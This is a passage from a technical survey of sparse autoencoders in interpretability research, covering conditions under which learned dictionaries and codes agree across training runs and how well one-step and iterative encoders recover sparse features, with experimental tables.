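Their experiments on Pythia-160M are consistent with this. In SAEs with this tied encoder, pairs of atoms that were often or strongly active together had inner products that were near zero or negative. During training, the average squared overlap across the dictionary rose, while the overlap weighted by joint activity fell from its peak. This is the favourable outcome, in which similar atoms are rarely active together.

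Most SAEs used in practice have a separate encoder, though, and for them the result reverses. The encoder can learn to ignore interference, so the atoms no longer have to be orthogonal, and pairs that fire together tend towards positive inner products. Interactions between different atoms amount to 40–50% of the squared length of the reconstruction, and 15–25% remains after positive and negative interactions cancel. On the codes that occur, ‖Ax‖² is therefore 18–33% larger than ‖x‖² on average, whereas the two averages would be equal for random atoms independent of the codes. SAEs that other researchers had trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 8 of Pythia-160M showed the same pattern, generally more strongly.

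The tied encoder's advantage also has a price. With TopK, it leaves 11.8% of the variance unexplained, compared with 8.3% for the separate encoder.

In DINOv2, Fel and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.28 between how strongly two atoms fire together and how similar they are. They note that training to reconstruct the data may by itself produce some positive relation. The correlation is computed over about 512 million pairs of atoms, but at most 28 atoms are active on any one token. It could be weak over all pairs but strong among the few that often fire together.

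Atoms that point in nearly opposite directions are usually active on different inputs. Sun and colleagues observed that in many such pairs, the active atom switches when the topic of the text changes. Other atoms are active on the same input and cancel each other to some degree. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) identifies a cluster of these SAE atoms in each of nine language models. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the squared lengths of the cluster's separate contributions add up to 457 times the squared length of their vector sum, so the contributions almost entirely cancel. The lowest ratio among the nine models was 1.9, in Gemma 2 9B. For random sets with the same number of atoms, the ratio was between 0.89 and 0.99.

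Retraining with other seeds gave clusters that partly agreed. On a scale where identical subspaces score 1, the agreement for Qwen was 0.36, compared with 0.04 expected by chance. For Pythia-160M, where the cluster spans 486 of the 768 dimensions, the agreement was 0.70, compared with 0.64 expected by chance. Large weights that nearly cancel made l1 minimization fail in the example with five atoms in three dimensions. Codes with such weights would be extremely rare if the atoms were random and the weights independent, but in these SAEs the training data produce them regularly.

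## Restricted isometry over the features that occur together

Even random atoms lack the restricted isometry that l1 minimization needs at k = 40 in the running example, because a few of the 6 × 10¹⁶⁹ sets of 80 atoms are badly conditioned. An SAE's data produce only a tiny fraction of those sets. Nelson and colleagues trained on 512 million tokens, which give at most about 10¹⁷ pairs of inputs. They therefore require the isometry bound only for the sets of atoms that the data produce, and call this the approximate restricted isometry property.

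### What the condition covers

Let S be the union of the supports of two codes drawn independently from the SAE's distribution of codes. A dictionary has approximate restricted isometry at level δ if multiplying a vector h by the dictionary changes ‖h‖² by a factor between 1 − δ and 1 + δ whenever h is zero outside some S that occurs with positive probability.

When δ is below 1, two different codes with observed supports always give different signals. The classical proof still works because the difference between two such codes is zero outside one of these unions.

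A vector may still have a second sparse code on a support that never occurs. In the earlier example of four atoms in three dimensions, suppose the data produce only the supports {a₁, a₂}, {a₁, a₃} and {a₁, a₄}. The union of any two contains three linearly independent atoms, and the condition holds with δ ≈ 0.82. But a₁ + a₂ equals √3 a₄ − a₃, which is a two-atom code on the unobserved support {a₃, a₄}. The guarantee therefore doesn't extend to a new kind of text, or to an experiment that activates a combination of features absent from the training data.

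*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead restricts the dictionary, so that ‖Ah‖₁ has a positive lower bound for every nonzero h with at most 2k nonzero entries. Every k-sparse code is then unique, whether or not it occurs in the data.

Approximate restricted isometry constrains even pairs of atoms that never fire on the same input. The two codes come from independent inputs, so any two atoms in use appear together in some union of supports, and δ can't be smaller than the coherence of the atoms in use. The near-opposite pairs that Sun and colleagues found, with cosines below −0.9, push δ above 0.9. This is too strict for nonnegative codes, because an atom and its opposite produce signals that are easy to tell apart. Nelson and colleagues avoid the problem by allowing negative weights, so that one atom can represent both directions.

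### A stable dictionary with unstable codes

Nelson and colleagues prove that the codes could differ even if every training run returned exactly the same atoms. Their dictionary starts with k orthogonal atoms and adds two more in the plane spanned by the last two of these. All remaining atoms lie in the span of the first k.

For k = 2, the first two atoms can be a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = (0, 1), and the added atoms can be b₁ = (1, 0.5)/1.118 and b₂ = (0.5, 1)/1.118. Then

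3a₁ + 2a₂ ≈ 2.98b₁ + 0.75b₂.

One encoder can use the first pair for every signal and another the second pair. Both encoders are continuous and produce identical reconstructions, so they have the same reconstruction error. For larger k, the two codes share the other k − 2 atoms.

This dictionary is extreme, since its atoms span only k dimensions. No SAE with k = 40 and such a dictionary could reconstruct activations that fill hundreds of dimensions. The theorem proves that stable atoms don't guarantee stable codes, but it doesn't show that trained SAEs fail in this way. *Diagnosing and Fixing Latent Recovery in Sparse Autoencoders* also points out that even exact reconstruction with the correct dictionary doesn't guarantee the correct codes.

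### When two SAEs must agree

The positive theorem concerns two SAEs trained on the same distribution. If both have approximate restricted isometry and a small enough error, their atoms and codes nearly agree, up to the order and signs of the atoms. It also needs the following:

- Varied supports. For every atom, some two observed supports share that atom and no other. An atom that fired on every input would break this assumption for all the others.
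- Varied coefficients. On each support, the coefficients must fill a region of positive volume in k dimensions. Features that are always present at one fixed strength fail this test, as does a position on a circle of fixed radius that takes two atoms to encode. Nelson and colleagues regard such failures as pathological.
- Bounded signals, and a reconstruction error of at most ε on every input.

The proof first matches supports and then atoms. The atoms in each support S of the first SAE span a k-dimensional subspace. Because the coefficients vary, k of the inputs with that support also share a support T in the second SAE and have codes that point in well-separated directions. Both SAEs reconstruct these inputs to within ε, so the spans of S and T nearly coincide.

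We can identify a single atom from two supports that share only that atom. Restricted isometry keeps their spans apart except along the shared atom, so the two matching supports in the second SAE must also share exactly one atom, which points in nearly the same direction. Repeating this for every atom gives the matching between the dictionaries.

The resulting bounds are explicit. Let

α = √(1 − (2δ/(1 + δ))²) and ρ = (1 + 2/α) · 2√k ε/(ζ√(1 − δ)),

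where ζ is the smallest singular value of the matrix formed by the k codes. If ρ is at most √(1 − δ)/4, each atom lies within 2ρ of its partner or its partner's negative. For signals of length at most B, the matched codes differ by at most 2ε/√(1 − δ) + 2√k ρ(B + ε)/(1 − δ). Both differences vanish as ε goes to zero.

An attempt to check the theorem in the proof assistant Lean, with help from GPT-6 Astra, revealed an error in the first version. The original assumption guaranteed k varied codes on S, but the inputs with those codes might have had many different supports in the second SAE. The revised assumption about positive volume fixes this. Lean has verified the explicit bounds, assuming a version of the variety condition. The step that derives this condition from the data distribution is proved in writing but not in Lean.

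For signals of length one and k = 40, the theorem requires the error ε to be below about 0.007, even if δ is zero and the codes are as varied as possible. The SAEs that Nelson and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M have typical relative errors of 38% to 42%, about 60 times that limit.

Realistic values of ζ make the requirement stricter. Since the second SAE could divide the inputs among 3 × 10⁹⁶ supports, the proof can guarantee only a ζ below 10⁻³⁹⁰⁰ in the running example. The theorem therefore identifies properties that make SAEs agree as their error approaches zero, but it gives no guarantee for any of the SAEs in the experiments.

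### An average that can be measured

Finding δ exactly would require the extreme eigenvalues of the Gram matrix for every observed union. Nelson and colleagues measure an average instead. If a set S has s atoms and its Gram matrix has eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_s, the measure is

R(S) = (1/s) Σ(λᵢ − 1)².

The eigenvalues average 1 because the atoms have unit length, so R(S) is their variance. The squares of the eigenvalues sum to the squares of all entries in the Gram matrix. Removing the diagonal leaves

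R(S) = (1/s) Σ ⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩², summed over all ordered pairs i ≠ j in S.

R(S) is an atom's total squared overlap with the rest of the set, averaged over the atoms. It is zero if the atoms are orthogonal. Multiplying the Gram matrix by a random Gaussian vector gives an estimate of R with little compute, so R can be used as a penalty during training.

For each input, Nelson and colleagues take the 2k atoms whose encoder outputs before the cut-off are largest in absolute value. These are the k active atoms and the k runners-up, not an actual union of two supports. The runners-up respond to the same input, so they are likely to overlap with the active atoms, and the procedure is meant to target the pairs of supports most likely to cause trouble.

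Random atoms provide a baseline for these values. The squared coordinates of a unit vector sum to 1, so in a random direction each averages 1/d. If we choose coordinates in which one atom is the first axis, its squared inner product with another random atom is the square of that atom's first coordinate, which also averages 1/d. Each of the s atoms has s − 1 others to overlap with, so the expected value is

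E[R(S)] = (s − 1)/d.

For s = 80 and d = 768 this is 79/768 ≈ 0.103. Individual random sets rarely differ from it by more than 0.005.

The standard TopK SAE on Pythia-160M has R = 0.183, so its squared overlaps are almost 80% larger than those of random atoms. Training with the penalty reduces R to 0.114, about 11% above the random baseline. By this measure, the penalty makes the selected atoms roughly as well conditioned as random atoms, but not better. A 768-dimensional space could hold 80 orthogonal atoms, so R could in principle be zero on the selected sets.

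### What the average can hide

Uniqueness depends on the smallest eigenvalue, but R is an average over all 80, so a single eigenvalue near zero barely changes it. Suppose the 80 atoms are random except that two are exact copies. The smallest eigenvalue is then zero and the codes are not unique, but R rises only from 0.103 to 0.128. We would measure the value of 0.114 if the atoms were random and more than 40% of the sets contained an exact duplicate, but also if all the overlaps were slightly larger than random and no set were close to dependent.

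An R below 1/79 ≈ 0.013 would guarantee that a set of s = 80 atoms is independent, because no eigenvalue differs from 1 by more than √((s − 1)R). No dictionary of 4,096 atoms can reach this value on uniformly random sets. R must average at least 0.084 over all sets of 80, by the calculation behind the Welch bound, which *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) applies to SAE atoms. R could be lower on the observed sets only if the dictionary's overlaps were mainly between atoms that do not occur together.

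Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, explain why the smallest eigenvalue matters for l1-penalized codes. The factor by which a change in the signal can change the code grows with the ratio of the overlap between active and inactive atoms to the smallest eigenvalue of the active atoms' Gram matrix. Finding the eigenvalues of an 80-by-80 matrix takes little computation, so one could report the smallest eigenvalue for thousands of actual unions alongside R. This would still cover only a sample of the unions, but it would detect duplicates that the average hides.

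### The experiments

Nelson and colleagues compared four SAEs, all with the running example's d, n and k:

- TopK, the standard version with nonnegative weights.
- AbsTopK, which keeps the 40 entries with the largest absolute values and allows negative weights.
- iSAE, which adds the penalty on R to AbsTopK.
- iSAE-ME, which also replaces the one-step encoder with a learned five-step encoder.

They trained each version several times with different random seeds, matched the atoms of each pair of runs by cosine similarity, and measured support overlap, which is the number of atoms active in both runs divided by the number active in at least one. They also computed codes with orthogonal matching pursuit on the learned dictionaries, which tests the dictionaries without the learned encoders.

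The synthetic signals are exact sums of 40 atoms from a known random dictionary, with positive or negative weights. The real activations come from Pythia-160M and DINOv2-Base.

| Data | Version | Squared error | R | Support overlap, SAE | Support overlap, matching pursuit | Average cosine of matched atoms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Synthetic | TopK | 0.447 | 0.098 | 0.113 | 0.172 | 0.606 |
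| | AbsTopK | 0.318 | 0.106 | 0.487 | 0.914 | 0.935 |
| | iSAE | 0.318 | 0.101 | 0.487 | 0.913 | 0.933 |
| | iSAE-ME | 0.001 | 0.102 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| Pythia-160M | TopK | 0.166 | 0.183 | 0.398 | 0.350 | 0.813 |
| | AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.183 | 0.631 | 0.398 | 0.873 |
| | iSAE | 0.179 | 0.114 | 0.526 | 0.472 | 0.858 |
| | iSAE-ME | 0.148 | 0.132 | 0.375 | 0.343 | 0.797 |
| DINOv2 | TopK | 0.217 | 0.163 | 0.519 | 0.320 | 0.836 |
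| | AbsTopK | 0.235 | 0.159 | 0.524 | 0.374 | 0.862 |
| | iSAE | 0.237 | 0.130 | 0.585 | 0.386 | 0.846 |
| | iSAE-ME | 0.191 | 0.137 | 0.356 | 0.305 | 0.807 |

On the synthetic data, all four values of R are close to the predicted 0.103, so the penalty has nothing to correct and makes no difference. Allowing negative weights helps a great deal, but the data were built with negative weights, so TopK would need two atoms per feature. The five-step encoder then raises the overlap from 0.487 to 0.997.

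On synthetic data, AbsTopK's dictionaries are stable, but its codes are unstable because the one-step encoder fails to recover them. Matching pursuit finds codes with an overlap of 0.914 from the same dictionaries, so the impossibility theorem does not explain the instability.

On a second synthetic dictionary, with atoms drawn from clusters, the method with the best conditioning differs from the one with the best agreement. iSAE has the lowest R, 0.095, but an overlap of only 0.497. iSAE-ME has the highest overlap, 0.873, with an R of 0.230. Codes can therefore be stable even when R is more than twice the random baseline.

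The results on real activations are less consistent. Two TopK runs on Pythia have an overlap of 0.398, which means they share about 23 of their 40 active atoms, and AbsTopK raises this to about 31. Adding the penalty then lowers the encoder's overlap on Pythia from 0.631 to 0.526, but raises it on DINOv2 from 0.524 to 0.585. With matching pursuit, the penalty raises the overlap on both models, which is the best evidence here that conditioning matters. The largest gain is from 0.398 to 0.472.

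The five-step encoder has the lowest error on both models but produces the least overlap, with about 22 shared atoms on Pythia, so a smaller error is not enough for agreement. Nelson and colleagues attribute the low overlap to the optimization.

The atoms on which two runs disagree tend to have small coefficients. On Pythia, the matched AbsTopK codes differ by only about 21% of their length, although roughly nine of the 40 atoms are different. Better agreement also didn't make the SAEs more useful for removing spurious correlations from a classifier. On that test, TopK scored 0.381, ahead of iSAE at 0.348 and iSAE-ME at 0.293.

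### Agreement and truth

Two runs can learn the same atoms and both be wrong. If training favours merged atoms such as "red triangle", every run may learn them. Nelson and colleagues accept this limit and treat agreement between runs as a minimum requirement.

Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, trained seven methods on synthetic data from known dictionaries of 3,072 to 12,288 atoms. Methods whose runs agreed more with each other also came closer to the true atoms and codes, with correlations of 0.90 and 0.99. But the synthetic data were built as sparse sums of single directions, and the analyst is partly trying to find out whether real activations have that structure.

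Their own method replaces the encoder with an l1-penalized optimization for each input. It also penalizes the similarity between each active atom and its closest active neighbour, which targets individual bad pairs rather than the average over all pairs. Over 36 configurations on four models, including Pythia-160M and DINOv2, the average cosine of matched atoms was 0.84 and the average correlation of their coefficients was 0.78. These figures are 1.9% and 13.3% better than those of the best competing method on each measure.

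Removing the similarity penalty on Pythia-160M with 12,288 atoms raises the cosine from 0.81 to 0.84, but the dictionary then contains 3,191 duplicated atoms. Choi and colleagues found that the score fell when they removed the duplicates, so part of the higher score comes from them. A dictionary can therefore have a high agreement score even when its codes are not unique.

### Agreement on subspaces

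The proof of the agreement theorem matches the subspaces and the atoms in separate steps, and real SAEs sometimes seem to match only in their subspaces. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 and checked how often each atom reappeared in another run with a cosine of at least 0.7. Many atoms reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none.

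The unstable atoms from different runs lay in similar subspaces, with lower effective dimension than the span of the stable atoms. They covered the same region of activation space, but the atoms themselves differed between runs. We would expect this where many atoms crowd into few dimensions, so that supports overlap too much for their intersections to identify a single atom. Removing the unstable atoms had little effect on the reconstruction or the model's predictions.

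Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) present the most direct challenge to the conditioning account in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*. In SAEs with 8,192 atoms on the 512-dimensional activations of Pythia-70M, they found that atoms with close neighbours in the same dictionary were more likely to reappear in other runs, although they had expected isolated atoms to be more stable. Given one stable and one unstable atom, the stable one had the closer neighbours 82% of the time.

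Matched atoms fired on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best match had a correlation of at most 0.03, so the matches did not arise just because the region was crowded. Close neighbours raise the coherence and therefore δ, so an atom can be stable without a low δ. However, all runs saw the data in the same order, which probably made the atoms easier to match.

The effect of k in the same study fits the conditioning account better. The share of stable atoms was 64% at k = 64, 56% at k = 128 and only 3% at k = 256. If the atoms were random, the smallest eigenvalue for the union of two supports would be about 0.25 at k = 64, 0.09 at k = 128 and almost zero at k = 256, where two supports together contain about as many atoms as there are dimensions. The comparison is only suggestive, since 69% of atoms at k = 256 never fired. But even among the atoms that Lim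 and colleagues counted as live, only about 16% were stable.

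## What a one-step encoder can recover

Most of the theorems so far assume l1 minimization or a search through every support. A standard SAE encoder, like a layer of a network, uses only one matrix multiplication and a cut-off. This takes much less computation, but it recovers far fewer active atoms, even with the correct dictionary.

### Interference

The simplest encoder takes the inner product of the signal with each atom. For unit-length atoms,

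⟨aᵢ, y⟩ = xᵢ + Σ xⱼ⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩, summed over the active atoms j other than i.

The first term is the coefficient we want, and the sum is interference. The sum has k − 1 terms if atom i is active and k terms if it isn't.

Suppose every active weight is 1. In the worst case, every inner product between atoms has size μ and the most harmful sign. An inactive atom can then score as high as kμ, and an active one as low as 1 − (k − 1)μ. A cut-off can separate the two groups if (2k − 1)μ is below 1. This is the same condition as the coherence rule, so the limit is again 15 active atoms in the running example, or 3 if the atoms are random.

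If the atoms are random, the terms partly cancel. Each inner product has mean zero and variance 1/d, so the interference on an inactive atom has a standard deviation of √(k/d). For d = 768 and k = 40 this is 0.23, well below an active atom's weight of 1. But with 4,056 inactive atoms, about 58 still score above 1/2. A TopK encoder that keeps the 40 highest scores recovers about 36 of the 40 active atoms.

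To get all of them right, the cut-off has to lie above the largest of n − k interference terms and below the lowest active score. The largest of N standard normal values is about √(2 log N), so this requires

d > 2k(√log(n − k) + √log k)².

The largest possible k is therefore of order d/log n instead of √d. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves that this threshold is sharp for Gaussian atoms and uniformly random supports as k and n/k grow. A direct normal approximation is more accurate at the size of the running example. By that estimate, TopK finds the exact support 99% of the time at k = 15 and half the time at k = 25, while the l1 threshold is 182.

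Unequal weights make no difference to l1 minimization, but they make recovery harder for TopK because interference from the large ones hides the small ones. If the 40 weights are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, TopK correctly identifies only about 26 of the atoms.

A network layer may also have to compute something new from the features it reads. Li and colleagues consider a layer that computes the AND of every pair of features, so each output unit must fire only if both of its features are active. By their formula with a finite-size correction, this would take about 3,500 dimensions for k = 40 and n = 4,096, compared with about 1,200 for reading the features one at a time.

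### Reading every sparse code

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, ask how many dimensions a linear readout needs to approximately recover every k-sparse code x with entries between −1 and 1. The readout has a vector bᵢ, called a probe, for each atom, and ⟨bᵢ, Ax⟩ must be within ε of xᵢ. We may choose both the atoms and the probes.

For fixed ε, order k² log n dimensions are enough. Random atoms in that many dimensions have a coherence below ε/k, so if each atom serves as its own probe, the interference stays below ε. In the other direction, Garg and colleagues prove that any choice of atoms and probes needs at least order

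k² log(n/k)/log k

dimensions. By comparison, l1 minimization can recover every k-sparse code from order k log(n/k) dimensions.

The proof of the lower bound uses the n-by-n matrix of responses ⟨bᵢ, aⱼ⟩, which has rank at most d. A theorem by Noga Alon shows that a matrix with ones on the diagonal and small entries elsewhere must have high rank. If d is too small, every set of about n/(4k) atoms therefore contains a pair with a response above ε/k in absolute value. Turán's theorem then implies that there are enough such pairs for some probe to respond this strongly to 2k atoms. At least k of these responses have the same sign, so a code that activates those k atoms produces an error above ε.

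Adding a bias and a ReLU doesn't help. For codes whose entries are all 0 or 1, Garg and colleagues prove the same lower bound for any increasing activation function, because a fixed cut-off on the linear readout could recover the same codes. The proof doesn't quite cover TopK, because its cut-off changes with the input.

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, consider a million features with 100 active at a time. They estimate that nonlinear recovery needs about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000, so a model with 4,096 dimensions would have enough for nonlinear recovery but not for linear. They get both figures by setting the unknown constants in the bounds to one. The l1 threshold for typical codes at this size is actually about 1,310 dimensions. The 20,000 figure is for a linear readout that never fails. With random atoms and equal weights,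 a one-step encoder would read typical codes correctly with about 5,000 dimensions or more.

The proof of the lower bound also requires the dictionary size n to exceed 5k³/ε². For k = 40 and ε = 1/2, that is 1.28 million atoms, so the bound does not apply to the running example.

### Reading typical codes

Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, fixes the support before drawing the atoms uniformly from the unit sphere. The weights can have any distribution that is independent of the atoms, as long as no weight exceeds 1 in size. Without noise, every inner product ⟨aᵢ, y⟩ lies within ε of its coefficient with probability at least 1 − η if

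d ≥ 2k log(2n/η)/ε².

Given the weights and aᵢ, the interference on atom i is a sum of at most k independent terms, each with tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with variance 1/d. The sum therefore exceeds ε in absolute value with probability at most 2 exp(−dε²/(2k)), and summing this probability over all n atoms gives the bound. With ε = 1/2 and η = 1%, the bound requires 109 dimensions per active atom. That guarantees k = 7 in the running example, while k = 40 would need about 4,360 dimensions.

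This is a non-uniform guarantee, and a network has only one dictionary. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, therefore fix the dictionary and let the code vary. Their encoder is ReLU(AᵀAx + b), the same form as the toy models of Elhage and colleagues. Each entry of x is 1 with probability k/n and otherwise 0, independently of the rest, so k is the average number of active atoms. The bias subtracts 1/2 plus the average interference on each atom. The output then has the same support as x with probability at least 1 − η if

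k ≤ (n/‖A‖²) × (1/(8 log(2n/η)) − μ/6).

For a tight frame, n/‖A‖² equals d, so k can be of order d/log n if μ is small compared with 1/log n. These are the two conditions from Tropp's random-support theorems, but the proof is much shorter because it applies Bernstein's inequality, a tail bound for sums of independent terms, to each atom separately and does not require bounding the eigenvalues of a random block.

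The result is weak at ordinary sizes. In the running example, it guarantees 99% success only up to an average of 2.9 active atoms, even when μ equals the Welch bound, and it guarantees nothing for a random dictionary with μ = 0.19. If n/d stays fixed and μ equals the Welch bound, the result allows more active atoms than the coherence rule once d exceeds about 8,000.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues find an exact test for the worst case. Some bias makes the encoder correct for every 0/1 code with up to k ones if and only if, for every atom, the sizes of its k largest positive inner products with other atoms and its k − 1 most negative ones add up to less than 1. Unlike restricted isometry, this condition is easy to check, by sorting the rows of the Gram matrix. With random atoms in the running example, it typically holds up to k = 3 or 4.

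They also find the largest k for equiangular tight frames, the dictionaries that meet the Welch bound exactly. If n is above d + 1, it is ⌊⌈1/μ⌉/2⌋, which is of order √d when n is at least 2d. For Gaussian atoms, they prove that the largest k lies between √(d/log n) and √d, up to constant factors.

Shi and colleagues stress that any claim about recovery needs a model of the inputs as well as a readout procedure. The models behind these results differ considerably:

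| Result | Dictionary | Codes | Dimensions | k in the running example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Garg and colleagues, upper bound | Random | All k-sparse codes with weights from −1 to 1 | Order k² log n | 2, for ε = 1/2 |
| Ivanitskiy and colleagues, worst case | Equiangular tight frame | All 0/1 codes with up to k ones | Order k² | 15, if such a frame exists |
| Vompa | Random | One fixed support, weights of size up to 1 | Order k log n | 7, with 99% success |
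| Ivanitskiy and colleagues, random support | Nearly tight, low coherence | 0/1 codes, each atom active independently | Order k log n | 2.9 on average, with 99% success |
| Li and colleagues | Random | 0/1 codes, uniformly random support | 2k(√log(n − k) + √log k)² | About 25, with 50% success |

### Training the encoder separately

Most SAEs learn an encoder matrix that differs from the transpose of the dictionary, and this can help a great deal when the atoms share a component. Garg and colleagues start with nearly orthogonal vectors cᵢ. They add a multiple of one fixed vector to each cᵢ to get the atoms, and the same multiple of a second vector, nearly orthogonal to the first, to each cᵢ to get the probes. Any two atoms can then be almost parallel, yet each probe still responds almost only to its own atom. A dictionary with high coherence can therefore be easy to read, provided the encoder's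 probes are nearly orthogonal to the shared component.

When the atoms are spread evenly, a separate encoder can reduce interference only a little. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) considers all probes that respond to their own atom with strength 1. Their squared response to other atoms, averaged over all pairs, is at least the square of the Welch value, the same bound that holds when the atoms are their own probes. In the running example, with 40 active weights of 1 or −1 at random positions, the typical size of the interference is therefore at least 0.21 for any linear encoder. Random atoms used as their own probes already give 0.23.

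Borobia and colleagues also computed the best possible probes for 40 released matrices, including the decoders of 24 SAEs. Even with these probes, the average squared response was 0.6% to 20% above the minimum, compared with at most 0.05% for random matrices of the same shapes. SAEs trained on a randomly initialised copy of a model came within 0.7% of the minimum, so most of the excess comes from what the model has learned, not from SAE training.

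This average weights every pair of atoms equally. A trained encoder can instead reduce interference between atoms that often fire together, while allowing more interference between other pairs. It then does better on combinations that were common in training but may do worse on new ones.

Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, trained a dictionary and a one-step TopK encoder together, using the true codes as targets. As long as d stayed above roughly k log(n/k), the recovered codes predicted a second network's activations almost perfectly. This result is better than the calculation for random atoms suggests, but errors on small coefficients barely affect their measure, the share of variance explained, and an ordinary SAE has no access to the true codes.

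Training without the true codes can favour the wrong encoder. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues) derives a formula for the SAE that minimizes reconstruction error and compares its codes with the true features. The two agree when the features are extremely sparse. Otherwise, interference generally shrinks some features. This can change which feature is strongest, and in severe cases a feature disappears from the code.

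### Wrong directions or a weak encoder

When an SAE returns the wrong code, either its dictionary or its encoder may be at fault. Barin-Pacela and colleagues separated the two using synthetic data with known atoms. Each signal was a sum of 10 atoms from a random dictionary of 50 to 10,000 atoms, with weights uniform between 0 and 1. They kept the dimension d just large enough for sparse recovery to be possible, for example 47 dimensions for 100 atoms.

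The test signals contained new combinations of features. During training, whenever the first atom was active, the other nine active atoms came from the first half of the dictionary, but in the test they came from the second half. A classifier then predicted from the recovered code whether the first atom's weight was above 1/2.

To find an upper limit, they gave the true dictionary to FISTA, an iterative algorithm that solves the Lasso separately for each input. With the resulting codes, the classifier was right about 97% of the time on new combinations for every dictionary size, so the signals contained enough information.

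Barin-Pacela and colleagues scored the codes by matching learned atoms to true ones and averaging the correlations between their coefficients. On new combinations, most SAEs scored between 0.15 and 0.4. Replacing the encoder with FISTA while keeping the SAE's dictionary hardly changed the scores. A classical method that alternates between running FISTA and updating the dictionary scored between 0.75 and 0.95, except on the largest problems. They conclude that the main problem is the dictionary, because a better encoder can't make up for atoms that point in the wrong directions.

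Every method that had to learn the atoms failed when the dictionary was large. With 5,000 atoms, the learned atoms had an average cosine of only 0.2 to 0.35 with the true ones, and just 3% of the atoms that a TopK SAE selected were correct. The classical method did no better at finding the directions. With 10,000 atoms its score fell to about 0.3, although it scored almost as well on new combinations as on familiar ones.

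The encoder does matter once the dictionary is good, as one of their results shows. With 100 atoms, the TopK SAE learned accurate directions, with an average cosine of 0.93. When the classical method started from this dictionary, its codes scored 0.87 on new combinations from the outset. But in a separate experiment with the same n and k, the TopK encoder's codes scored only 0.35 to 0.45, even on familiar combinations and with up to 100,000 training samples. About half of the atoms it selected were correct. This nearly matches the interference calculation, which predicts that with random atoms in 47 dimensions, a one-step encoder given the true dictionary would get five or six of the ten atoms right.

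The true atoms of real activations are unknown, so they could compare only how useful the codes were. They trained classifiers on eight text datasets using codes from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Average accuracy was 95.8% for the classical method, 94.6% for a TopK SAE and 95.6% for the raw activations. These tests didn't involve new combinations of features, because no public benchmark holds out known combinations of concepts in natural text.

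### Taking more than one step

A second step can remove most of the interference. In the running example with equal weights of 1, the first TopK step finds 36 of the 40 active atoms and selects four wrong ones. If we subtract the sum of the 40 selected atoms from the signal, the 36 correct atoms cancel, leaving the four missed atoms minus the four wrong ones. The interference then comes from eight atoms, so its standard deviation falls from 0.23 to √(8/768) ≈ 0.10. The missed atoms score near 1, the wrong ones near −1 and all others near 0, so adding the atoms that score above 1/2 and removing those that score below −1/2 corrects every mistake.

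The correction takes more steps when the weights are unknown. Vompa built an SAE on this principle and called it IHT-SAE, after the classical method iterative hard thresholding. It starts from an ordinary TopK code, multiplies the unexplained part of the signal by the transposed dictionary, adds a multiple of the result to the code, and keeps the k largest entries again. Vompa compared it with TopK and with an SAE that uses matching pursuit, which subtracts one atom at a time. All three used k = 32 on activations from the image model CLIP and the language model Qwen3-4B.

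The table gives the share of variance that each SAE explains and the increase in the model's own loss when its reconstruction replaces the original activations:

| Encoder | Variance explained, CLIP | Loss increase, CLIP | Loss increase, Qwen3-4B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TopK, one step | 70.0% | 0.056 | 0.100 |
| IHT-SAE, 4 further steps | 75.1% | 0.029 | 0.098 |
| IHT-SAE, 16 further steps | 75.8% | 0.026 | 0.132 |
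| Matching pursuit, 32 steps | 76.2% | 0.020 | 0.041 |

Each SAE learned its own dictionary, so the gains may come partly from better atoms. The scores also measure reconstruction, and Nelson and colleagues found that a five-step encoder could reconstruct better but be less consistent across training runs.

On CLIP, the extra steps helped with either method. On Qwen3-4B, every SAE explained about 99.9% of the variance, but only matching pursuit clearly reduced the damage to the model. Vompa attributes this to a few of the language model's coefficients being far larger than the rest. Matching pursuit subtracts the largest contributions first, so they interfere less with the search for the small ones.
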